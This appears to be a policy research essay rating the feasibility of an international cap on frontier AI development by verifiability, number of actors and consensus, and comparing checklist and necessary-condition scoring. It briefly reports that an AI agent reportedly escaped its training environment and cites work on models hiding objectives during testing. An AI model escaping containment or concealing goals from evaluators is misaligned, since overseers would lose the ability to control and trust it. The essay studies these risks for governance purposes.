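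The most striking result is that at least 34 of the 50 Indian villages were highly successful without accountable monitors, which were part of most successful combinations in the earlier study. Only three villages had such monitors. Vallury and colleagues suggest that the non-profit organisation may have acted as an outside supervisor. If so, villages needed someone to oversee the people in charge, but it didn't have to be the farmers. Such a substitution within a requirement is easy to mistake for evidence that the requirement doesn't exist.

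In *Social-Ecological Institutional Fit in Volunteer-Based Organizations*, Whittaker, Crippen and colleagues (2021) studied 31 organisations that look after lakes in Wisconsin and found that different combinations of principles and local conditions led to the same results. They analysed several outcomes separately, including water clarity, fish numbers and participation. Most of the people involved don't depend on the lakes for a living, so the stakes are low, and rival states may not have as many routes to success.

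### Environmental treaties

International environmental agreements are closer to the regimes that interest arms control analysts, because their members are states and no higher authority can force them to comply. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two databases. The Oslo-Seattle database divides 14 regimes into components and periods to get 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. The International Regimes Database divides 23 regimes into 92 parts. Two experts separately coded 80 of those parts, so the total of 172 codings overstates the evidence.

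Neither database is about verifiability or the number of actors. Their closest match is to the two halves of consensus. Uncertainty, or poor understanding of the problem, makes it harder for the parties to agree on the danger. Conflicting interests, which make a problem "malign", make it harder to agree on limits.

In the Oslo-Seattle data, a malign problem was not decisive by itself. After controlling for other factors one at a time, malignancy had an average correlation of −0.11 with changes in behaviour, compared with −0.36 for uncertainty. But Breitmeier and colleagues call the combination of a malign problem and poor understanding "lethal" to problem solving. Good knowledge reduced the harm from conflicting interests. The other database showed a similar but weaker pattern for problem solving and none for compliance, and malignancy by itself mattered more there.

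This pattern resembles an either-or requirement, where a regime needs a well-understood problem or compatible interests, and lacking both is very damaging. A simple checklist can't represent that, because it subtracts the same amount for conflicting interests whether or not the parties understand the problem. The strict rule can't represent it either, because some regimes did well with one of the two weaknesses.

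Breitmeier and colleagues also report the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour. The odds are 19 to 1, or 95%, when a regime with a high capacity for solving problems deals with a problem that is well understood and not malign. They are 1 to 8, or about 11%, when a low-capacity regime deals with a problem that is malign and highly uncertain. Capacity here includes the regime's institutions, the distribution of power and the skill of its leaders.

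Both rules agree on these two combinations, one with all three favourable conditions and the other with none. They differ on regimes with one or two. Suppose each condition multiplies the odds by the same amount, as in a checklist. For the odds to rise from 1:8 to 19:1 in three equal steps, each condition must multiply them by about 5.3. A regime with one favourable condition would then have about a 40% chance of success, and a regime with two would have about 78%. If all three conditions were necessary, two would be hardly better than none. The quoted odds fit either account, although an 11% chance with no favourable conditions is hard to reconcile with strict necessity.

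#### Knowledge, power and voting rules

In the QCA results for the Oslo-Seattle data, one route to better behaviour combines good knowledge of the problem, majority voting, and a balance of power that favours the "pushers", the states that want the regime to do more. Good knowledge is part of all but one of the routes to high effectiveness. In the other database, it is part of every route the analysis found. It was not sufficient, however, and many routes to failure did not involve poor knowledge.

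Knowledge is therefore the best candidate for a necessary condition in these data, though the one exception qualifies the claim. The analysis is also fragile, because most of the Oslo-Seattle results rest on 16 to 32 cases, some from the same regime, and change with the cut-off between "high" and "low".

Power and voting rules are harder to interpret. Breitmeier and colleagues call them functional equivalents in some situations, and their examples are of failure. A demanding decision rule such as unanimity can make a regime ineffective, and so can a balance of power that favours reluctant states. Once one obstacle is present, adding the other makes little difference. If either obstacle is enough for failure, success requires the absence of both. An analyst who reads "equivalent" as meaning that one factor can make up for the other therefore gets the wrong rule.

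In the International Regimes Database, models that add up the factors classified 73% to 88% of compliance outcomes correctly, depending on the model. They did worse on whether a regime helped to solve the problem, getting 63% to 81% right, compared with about half for a coin flip. This fits Dawes's finding that sums often predict well even when the true relationship isn't additive.

Breitmeier and colleagues used the same approach to test whether changes in the factors could predict changes in a regime's effectiveness over time. The models predicted many of the improvements but missed every decline. A defender of necessary conditions would suspect that a regime declined because it lost one thing it needed while its total stayed high. It might also have declined for reasons that neither database records, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

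### What it would take to decide

The shortage of cases is less serious than it seems. Suppose that 70% of regimes with exactly two factors succeed if the checklist is right, and 10% if the strict rule is nearly right. Five independent cases of such regimes would usually be enough to distinguish the two rules, because the chance of at least three successes would be about 84% under the checklist and less than 1% under the strict rule.

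Coding errors are the bigger problem. If an analyst has a 20% chance of getting each factor wrong, a regime that has all three will appear to have exactly two about 38% of the time. Because such regimes tend to succeed, these errors would add successes to the two-factor cases that decide between the rules, making the checklist look better than it is. Hindsight can bias the comparison the other way, since analysts who know a treaty failed may look harder for a missing factor and find one.

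The cases that would test whether a regime needs consensus are the least likely to appear in a list. Governments that disagree about limits seldom sign a treaty, and historians of arms control mostly study agreements and serious attempts at them. Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is the exception rather than the rule, yet they code 29 of their 44 cases as at least partly successful, because their list leaves out nearly all the cases in which nobody attempted arms control. A list of regimes therefore can't show how often a lack of consensus prevents a regime from forming.

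The evidence is good enough to reject both rules in their simplest forms. Having few actors isn't necessary for every regime, since the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers worked without it. Having any two factors isn't always sufficient, since the submarine rules had verifiability and formal consensus and still failed. None of these cases is a clear and lasting success without consensus, but in hardly any of them was consensus the only factor missing. Whether verifiability is necessary depends on whether the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded and whether a defector counts as a means of verification.

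## How AI rates on verifiability, number of actors and consensus

The ratings here are for an international limit on developing the most capable AI systems, because AI as a whole is too broad to rate. A ban on autonomous weapons, a labelling rule for chatbots and a cap on the largest models would all get different ratings. The limit might cap the computing power used to train a model on data, or it might cap what the finished model can do.

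The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured these factors on a common scale, and another analyst could defend different figures from the same evidence.

| Factor | What 0 would mean | What 1 would mean | Central rating | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | No party can tell whether the others comply | Every party can check everything the limit covers | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
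| Number of actors | Almost everyone must cooperate | One actor could impose the limit alone | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Consensus | The actors who matter agree on neither the danger nor the limits | They agree on both | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Each end of a range is a rating that a careful analyst could reach by giving more weight to one part of the evidence. The ranges aren't statistical margins of error.

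### Verifiability

The case for a high rating starts with hardware. Companies train the most capable models on large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and people can measure how much there is.

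According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, states can broadly track a rival's investment in computing and power without its cooperation, but they can't reliably tell what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

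Harack and colleagues assess each kind of agreement twice, once for the time of writing and once for five years later, assuming serious effort in between.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
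| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on developing the most capable systems is mainly a rule about computations in data centres, so its verdict changes from "No" to "Yes". Under one scheme that would bring this about, states would install single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that all parties have checked, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them.

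Harack and colleagues' forecast is more credible because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions: algorithms improve fast, the rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a treaty must reach even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. The forecast describes what governments could build if they made the effort, and it isn't evidence that they are building it.

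Inspectors could do some of the verification before the technology for the rest is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and checking that a test result belongs to the model in question. Inspectors could start on the first task at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. The second looks difficult, and most of the methods in the study need years of research. But Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes can check many kinds of claim. Informants exposed both the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's secret nuclear work, which supports their argument for using such sources.

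Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness, and the results are less encouraging. Inspections, basic power monitoring and the records that cloud companies already keep for billing are ready to use. Software for recognising AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperate. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in all.

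That is longer than the five years in the Oxford Martin report. Part of the difference may be that equipment added to existing data centres doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and Ansari found that none of them had an independent technical way to check those figures.

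#### Computing power or capability

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so negotiators might prefer to limit capability directly, but that would be harder to verify. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguish showing that a model has a property from showing that it lacks one. Behavioural tests can do the first, but they can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that concealed an objective during testing would leave the same record as one that never had it. The same problem affects claims that a model's most dangerous capabilities stay below some level.

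Examining a model's internal workings helps detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside verifiers don't normally get the access this method requires. Of the seven laws and governance frameworks Seth and Sankarapu examined most closely, none matched all its claims to what independent verifiers could check.

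Developers have started to discuss a shared measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that they compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it had two equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

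The reply from OpenAI's rival Anthropic shows how far this is from a measure that a treaty could use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. He stresses that loss describes a model after only the first stage of training and doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149.

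The companies' figures also can't be compared directly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own private code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that scores vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into fragments.

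Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by making a single test set for all companies. They worry more that companies could game the measure, and conclude that a limit would need either good faith or competent outside auditors who can read the training algorithms and data. They support a perplexity limit provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

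The form of the limit therefore makes a large difference to the rating.

| What the limit covers | How parties would check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | Inspections, chip counts, cameras | Feasible now, if states admit inspectors |
| How much computing goes into training | Verification hardware, records, a jointly checked data centre | Probably feasible after several years' work |
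| How capable a model is | Tests and a shared yardstick | No common scale and no agreed judge |
| Whether a model has hidden objectives | Examination of its internal workings | Promising methods, but verifiers lack access |

A rating of 0.4 reflects what parties could check soon after signing, which is the location of chips and the size of data centres, with only weak assurance about what the chips are doing. A rating of 0.8 depends on the five-year effort succeeding and the limit being on computing power. The central rating of 0.6 is for a regime that begins with inspections and gets better equipment over its first several years. An analyst who takes the Oxford Martin report's "No" literally, or who wants a ceiling on capability, could reasonably choose a rating below 0.4.

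All three figures assume that inspectors are allowed in. Scher and Thiergart write that verification would require substantial political will and some participation by the inspected countries, so verifiability partly depends on consensus. To avoid counting the same weakness twice, the verifiability rating covers only what inspectors could find out once admitted, and the consensus rating covers whether governments would admit them.

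### Number of actors

An analyst can count the governments that would sign the limit, the companies that would have to obey it or the suppliers that could enforce it.

| Who must cooperate | Approximate number | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of the states with the leading developers | 2 | 0.8 |
| Makers of advanced chips and of the machines that produce them | 4 | 0.8 |
| Leading developers | 10 | 0.6 |
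| Leading developers and everyone close behind them | 15 or more, and probably rising | 0.5 |

The simplest count of the actors is two governments, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study as an answer to how the United States and China could verify a bilateral agreement. Counting only two actors assumes that each government can control the companies on its territory. That is plausible for both countries, because a company can't easily hide a large data centre from the state that regulates its power supply.

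Counting suppliers gives a similar result. According to Ansari, three companies dominated the production of advanced processors in 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The world had fewer than two dozen factories for chips below 14 nanometres. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips without every developer's agreement.

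Suppliers have less control over chips they have already sold, and their position may weaken. Ansari warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter, while the controls would take years to develop. An analyst rating a regime that starts in 2032 should be less confident about a count of four.

Counting developers gives a larger number. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the White House meeting. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, which leaves five developers. Adding Amazon and the leading Chinese companies brings the total to perhaps ten. This count matters if governments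 don't act and the companies must agree among themselves.

#### Why a short lag matters

The number of actors also depends on how far behind the other developers are, including those who make open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Suppose the leading developers stop at today's level for two years and the closest follower is three months behind. If the followers keep up their pace, the closest one reaches that level after three months, and for the other 21 months the limit works only if followers stop too. The leaders could maintain the limit alone for six months if the lag were six months, and for the full two years if it were three years. A shorter lag therefore increases the number of parties that must cooperate, even if the number of leading developers stays the same.

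Open release makes this worse. A government can order a developer to withdraw a closed model that crosses the limit, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone with enough computing power can develop it further.

Still, a comparison of released models can make the lag look shorter than it is, because the leaders may have stronger models they haven't released. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Followers may also learn from the leaders' published models and methods. If so, they would slow down when the leaders stopped.

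A short lag between leaders and followers doesn't by itself refute the count of two, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover any follower in either country. It does undermine the idea that one government would be enough. Scher and Thiergart mention that the United States might control frontier development alone, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead. But if that lead were only a few months, a limit the United States imposed alone wouldn't last long.

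This is why the central rating of 0.8 is also the top of the range. Two governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers and their closest followers are a small group by arms control standards, but one government would probably not be enough. The low end, 0.5, applies if governments can't or won't restrain open releases, or if developers in other countries get close to the frontier while the regime is in force.

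### Consensus

Governments would have to sign an international limit, so their agreement matters most. Developers and the public influence governments, and developers would also have to implement the limit.

#### Developers

The leading American developers have moved towards agreeing that there is a danger. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

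*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles of Altman and Brockman's proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. They say this set the company back against its competitors. If so, the pause is better evidence of OpenAI's views than a statement.

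Agreement on the limits themselves is much weaker. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Anthropic hasn't accepted loss as a sufficient measure. Pachocki and Kaplan represent only two of the ten or so developers that a limit would have to cover. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that developers should perhaps pace AI progress, but argues that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

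The September accord is the closest American companies have come to a common commitment. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Open Magazine reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. But it is voluntary and falls well short of limiting development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

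#### Governments

The American government has agreed to talk to China about AI but has been reluctant to go further. At a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected calls to cooperate on safety. An incident channel is useful and has a precedent in the Cold War hotline, but it doesn't commit either side to limit anything.

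China's government talks more readily about the dangers of AI than about slowing its development. On 14 September, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The next day, he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

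On 8 December a journalist asked the ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had said that the industry should not pause on its own without a global agreement that included China. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said neither yes nor no, according to *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Mao called for timely measures to prevent a loss of control, and for a global framework with broad consensus, reached through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies.

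This could be a polite refusal or an opening bid. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, supports the second reading, arguing that Beijing wants an equal say in setting the standards. Either way, the two governments have agreed on neither the forum nor the content. Beijing wants a process open to all countries, which would increase the number of actors if every member's consent were required. Washington has accepted bilateral talks but not joint work on safety.

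Much of the support for limits is conditional. OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and Amodei wants China included. If these conditions are sincere, consensus could rise quickly once one party made a credible offer, because each party that agreed would remove another's reason for refusing. But the conditions may instead be a convenient way to support limits that nobody expects to happen. It's hard to tell which is true from statements alone, and this is one reason for the wide range.

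#### Publics

Public concern makes regulation easier, as Watts found for weapons, but opinion polls deserve only modest weight here. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast hasn't endorsed a particular limit or agreed to let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres to check compliance. Such answers are much stronger evidence of agreement on the danger than of agreement on what to do about it. The consensus rating is therefore based mainly on the views of developers and governments.

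#### From the evidence to a rating

An analyst needs to rate agreement on the danger and agreement on the limits separately before combining them. A reasonable rating for agreement on the danger is 0.5, because leading developers are concerned and both governments acknowledge that AI carries risks, but they don't clearly agree on how serious those risks are or how soon they might arrive. For agreement on the limits, 0.1 seems fair, because no two of the main parties have publicly accepted the same threshold, measure and means of enforcement.

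The ordinary average of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, and the geometric mean, which gives less credit for an uneven pair, is 0.22. The central rating of 0.25 lies between them. An analyst who thinks that only agreement on limits counts would use 0.1, and one who thinks that shared alarm usually leads to limits could use 0.5. A rating above 0.5 would be hard to defend unless the United States and China publicly accepted at least one common limit, and China did not take an easy opportunity on 8 December to say that it would.

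## How the same AI ratings yield opposite verdicts

The central ratings for an international limit on the most capable AI systems are 0.6 for verifiability, 0.8 for number of actors and 0.25 for consensus. The table shows the results of combining them under five rules. The pass mark for the overall score and the minimum for each factor are both 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
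| Additive checklist, equal weights | (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.25) / 3 = 1.65 / 3 | 0.55 | Passes |
| Yes-or-no checklist, two ticks out of three | 0.6 and 0.8 reach 0.5, but 0.25 doesn't | 2 ticks | Passes |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or of 0.12 | 0.49 | Just fails |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/0.6 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.25) = 3 / 6.92 | 0.43 | Fails |
| Strict rule, all three factors necessary | Lowest of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.25 | 0.25 | Ruled out |

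The AI ratings for verifiability and number of actors are 0.1 and 0.3 above the pass mark, while the rating for consensus is 0.25 below it. Under the additive checklist, the combined surplus of 0.4 outweighs the shortfall of 0.25, so the regime passes by 0.15, or an average of 0.05 per factor. Under the strict rule, the regime fails because a surplus on other factors can't offset the shortfall in consensus.

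The additive checklist passes a regime and the strict rule rejects it when the weighted average reaches the pass mark but at least one factor treated as necessary is rated below its minimum. If the minimums equal the pass mark, this can't happen to a regime with the same rating on every factor.

Conversely, a regime can clear every minimum and still have too low an average if the minimums are lower than the pass mark or some factors aren't necessary. This disagreement is milder than one between "feasible" and "ruled out", which can't both be right, because clearing every minimum only means that a regime isn't ruled out, not that it will succeed.

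The choice of rule matters most when ratings are uneven. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) ranked ten invented countries by 17 methods. One method was the ordinary average, and 13 of the other 16 rankings had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the ranking it produced. Even ranking by the lowest indicator moved no country more than two places. The two countries whose positions varied most were ones the researchers had designed to be excellent on some indicators and terrible on others.

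They also suggest measuring how much a rule penalizes uneven ratings by comparing an uneven case with an even one that has the same average. A regime rated 0.55 on every factor would score 0.55 under all the averages in the table and under the lowest-rating rule. The AI limit scores 100% of that under the ordinary average, 90% under the geometric mean, 79% under the harmonic mean and 45% under the lowest-rating rule.

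### How easily the verdicts change

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Average | Lowest necessary factor | Additive checklist | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central ratings | 0.55 | 0.25 | Passes | Ruled out |
| Number of actors falls to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Fails | Ruled out |
| Verifiability falls to 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.25 | Fails | Ruled out |
| Consensus falls to 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Just passes | Ruled out |
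| Consensus rises to 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | Passes | Not ruled out |
| Consensus has half the weight | 0.48 | 0.25 | Fails | Ruled out |
| Only verifiability and number of actors are necessary | 0.55 | 0.60 | Passes | Not ruled out |
| The same, and number of actors falls to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Fails | Not ruled out |

The consensus rating is the hardest of the three to estimate, but it doesn't change the additive verdict. With the other two ratings at their central values, the limit passes across the full range of consensus ratings, from 0.1 to 0.5. It fails if number of actors drops below 0.65 or verifiability below 0.45. An analyst who uses the checklist should therefore focus on how many governments must take part and what inspectors could find. Under the strict rule, the same analyst should start with consensus, because better evidence on the other two ratings can't make the limit pass.

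If every combination of ratings within the three ranges is equally likely, the two rules give opposite verdicts in about 60% of combinations and both reject the limit in nearly all the rest. Both favour it only when consensus is at the very top of its range. The ranges aren't probability distributions, so the 60% is only a rough indication that the disagreement doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers.

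Varying one rating at a time may also be too optimistic, because the ratings aren't independent. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the intensity of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The bilateral START I treaty of 1991 scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. They found that multilateral negotiations produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. Their score measures the verification a treaty provides for, which isn't quite what verifiability means here. Still, if more countries had to join an AI agreement, its verifiability would probably fall along with its rating for number of actors.

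#### Weights and exponents

If the other two factors share the remaining weight equally, the additive score is 0.7 − 0.45w, where w is the weight on consensus. The score falls below 0.5 when w is more than about 0.44. An analyst who gives consensus half the weight therefore rejects the limit without believing that any factor is necessary.

That 44% is the rate at which consensus trades off against the other criteria, not a measure of how important consensus is. When the components of an index conflict, *Ratings and rankings* (2011) recommends either a rule that lets high scores offset low ones less or no overall score. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked invented countries, changing the weights altered the ranking about as much as changing the rule did.

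Lowering the exponent of a power mean moves it from the ordinary average toward the lowest rating. The limit passes when the exponent is above about 0.11 and fails when it is below. It narrowly fails under the geometric mean, which has an exponent of 0, but a consensus rating of 0.261 would be enough for it to pass.

Nobody can rate consensus that precisely. The rating of 0.25 was a compromise between 0.30 and 0.22, the results of two ways of combining agreement on the danger with agreement on the limits. The limit passes if consensus is rated 0.30, which gives a geometric mean of 0.52, but fails at 0.22, which gives 0.47. An analyst who prefers the geometric mean should report the result as too close to call.

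#### Whether consensus is necessary

The strict verdict depends on treating consensus as necessary, but there are arguments against doing so. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get Beijing to accept a mutual deal, so pressure would partly substitute for agreement.

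Neither argument makes consensus unnecessary. Trusting a rival to comply is different from agreeing with that rival about the danger and the limits. Wagman's warning signs have to be shared, so the two governments would need to agree on what should trigger the brakes. American pressure can replace some of China's agreement, but only if the American government wants a deal enough to apply it. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that neither leader seemed interested. A more defensible version of the strict rule would require consensus in at least one of the two governments and enough leverage to bring in the other. The limit would probably fail that test too, based on the September evidence.

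### What to improve first

Raising verifiability from 0.6 to a perfect 1.0 lifts the average from 0.55 to 0.68, but the strict verdict doesn't change because the lowest rating is still 0.25. Raising consensus from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the average less, to 0.63, but the limit no longer fails the strict rule.

Under the equally weighted checklist, the best investment is in whichever factor costs least to raise by 0.1. For AI that is probably verifiability, because engineers can develop inspection equipment with money and time, without Washington and Beijing agreeing first. Under the strict rule, the work should go to the weakest factor, even if progress there is slow and expensive. Dul compares a missing necessary condition to an empty fuel tank, which the driver has to fill before anything else about the car matters.

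A 0.1 increase in either consensus or verifiability is enough to pass. Raising consensus lifts the geometric mean from 0.49 to 0.55, while raising verifiability lifts it to 0.52.

A change that makes the main weakness worse can even raise the checklist score. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that when people use a fully compensatory index as a target, they can raise the score with the least effort by improving whatever is easiest, even if something essential deteriorates. Suppose American negotiators insist on more intrusive inspections, which raise verifiability by 0.2 but lower consensus by 0.1. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.58, while consensus falls to 0.15, further below any minimum an analyst is likely to set.

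However, work on verification could raise consensus. Scher and Thiergart point out that effective verification could help bring about international agreements, as it has before. This is plausible for AI, since a government that doubts it could catch a rival cheating may refuse a limit. For verification alone to lift consensus to 0.5, each 0.1 increase in verifiability would have to raise consensus by about 0.06, all the way up to perfect verifiability. That seems unlikely when part of the disagreement is over whether to slow down at all.

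Work on the weakest factor also doesn't have to come first. Verification equipment takes years to develop, whereas a frightening accident could change governments' minds in weeks. If engineers waited for consensus before starting, the regime might fail because compliance couldn't be verified. So an analyst who accepts the strict rule can still recommend funding verification now, as long as nobody counts that spending as progress on the factor that currently rules the regime out.

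### The cost of each error

An analyst who uses the additive checklist is more likely to back a regime that can't last, while one who uses the strict rule is more likely to abandon a regime that could have lasted.

Suppose all three factors are necessary, and the analyst has an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether each is present. The table compares the strict rule with a checklist that requires two of the three.

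| Error | Strict rule | Two ticks out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a regime that has all three factors | 27% | 3% |
| Accepting a regime that lacks one of them | 8% | 83% |

With six necessary factors, the strict rule's error rates become 47% and 6%. Askira Gelman (2009), in *The Asymmetric Nature of Decision Errors in Multi-Criteria, Satisficing Decisions*, found the same pattern in 12,000 simulations with up to ten requirements. Each added requirement made a decision maker more likely to miss a good option and less likely to accept a bad one. *Subset conjunctive rules* describes a similar choice in medicine. Restricting biopsies to patients with every symptom of breast cancer may miss too many cases, but offering them to anyone with a single symptom means almost everyone gets one.

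These error rates hold only if every factor is necessary. If consensus isn't, a regime with only the other two factors could work, and the strict rule would wrongly reject it 92% of the time. More accurate ratings would push that rate toward 100%, because the analyst would more often correctly find that consensus was missing.

How bad each error is depends on what happens afterwards. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the people behind a detailed plan for an internationally coordinated slowdown, warns that a slowdown that comes too early or has poor rules can be worse than none. Such a slowdown can use up political will and the leaders' head start, and more chips may accumulate in the meantime, so AI would advance faster if the race resumed. The post puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one based only on harsh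 caps on computing power, and 20% with none.

From these figures, we can estimate how likely a slowdown must be to succeed for an attempt to be worthwhile. The post doesn't give the chance of a great future after a failed attempt, so suppose it is 10%. Compared with doing nothing, a crude slowdown then raises the chance of a great future by 30 percentage points if it holds and lowers it by 10 if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile if the slowdown's chance of holding exceeds 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. If failure would leave no chance of a great future, the threshold rises to 40%. For the well-run version, the thresholds are about 12% and 21%.

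By this reasoning, abandoning a workable regime is the worse error, so an analyst should be willing to back one that will probably fail. But the estimates come from a supporter of slowing down. Someone who thinks AI development has a good chance of going well without a slowdown would see less to gain and more to lose, so they would want much better odds. The post also cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Those odds exceed all four thresholds, though not by much in the worst case.

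A mistaken rejection is also harder to notice. When a regime collapses, everyone can see that the analyst was wrong. If governments never try to build one, there is no failure to examine, and the lack of a regime may seem to confirm that none was possible.

A government that doesn't want limits can also exploit a strict rule by demanding a minimum that no agreement could meet. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a similar doubt about the superpowers' negotiations. Judging by the official records, checking compliance was by far the biggest obstacle, but it was never clear how far the stated concerns reflected a real desire for enforceable agreements. Analysts should be wary of accepting a minimum set by a government that would be happy to see the talks fail.

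### A complete halt and a partial slowdown

The calculations so far used a minimum of 0.5 for every factor, whatever the limit was meant to achieve. But the minimums should be higher for more ambitious aims, as in the bottleneck tables of Dul and colleagues. A regime that only has to delay dangerous systems for two years can work despite weaknesses that would cause one meant to prevent them for decades to fail.

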